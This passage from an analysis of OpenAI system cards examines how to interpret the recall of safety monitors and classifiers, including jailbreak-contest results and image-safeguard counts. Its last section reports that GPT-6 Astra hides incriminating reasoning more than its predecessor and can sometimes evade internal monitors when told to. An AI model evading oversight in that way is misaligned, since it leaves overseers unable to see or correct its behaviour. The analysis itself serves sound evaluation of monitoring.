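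The two stages also miss different harmful prompts, so the recall of the whole system depends on both. If the cybersecurity topic classifier passed on 90% of harmful prompts and the reasoning monitor caught 77.8% of those, the system would catch 70%. The true figure could be higher, since clearly harmful prompts may be easier than average to recognise as cybersecurity-related. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight safety model, describes how OpenAI similarly uses small classifiers to choose what its internal reasoning monitor reads. If a team labels only what such a classifier passes on, everything else is a coverage gap.

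For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the biology monitors from ChatGPT agent and reprinted their results without testing them again. Those figures therefore describe the earlier test set, and GPT-5's responses may be easier or harder to classify. The GPT-5 system card also reports a small new test on jailbreaks. Participants in a red-teaming contest run by Gray Swan submitted 277 jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI grouped the reports into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged the other two to be grading errors. Without those two, the monitor caught 58 out of 58, and the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 94% if the examples are independent. Examples of the same type of jailbreak probably aren't. Because OpenAI reviewed ten examples of every type, the results would also need to be weighted if some types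 were much more common than others.

The counts for image safeguards in OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show how a figure for the whole system can hide a difference in recall. OpenAI used prompts designed to elicit images that break its rules. In thinking mode, few of the images broke them, so OpenAI ran the prompts several times to measure recall more accurately.

| Mode | Images generated | Images that broke the rules | Caught by safeguards | Recall | Images that were safe or caught |
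|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 3,112 | 685 | 658 | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 | 406 | 87.5% | 99.2% |

The last column is almost the same for both modes, although the safeguards missed 12.5% of the violations in thinking mode and only 3.9% in instant mode. The model generated far fewer violations in thinking mode, which made up for the lower recall. The 6,944 images come from repeated prompts, so they provide less evidence than the same number of images from different prompts would.

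Some later cards report flags or describe monitors without giving the monitors' accuracy. OpenAI's March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a two-stage cybersecurity monitor, but the section on it gives no recall or precision. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

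That halving would measure the change in behaviour only if the monitor had the same recall and false positive rate for both models. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. If recall were 80% for Sol and 60% for Astra, with no false flags, half as many flags would mean that misaligned behaviour fell by only a third. The improvement may well be real, because the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra. To measure the size of the improvement, OpenAI would need to label random samples of unflagged tasks from both models.
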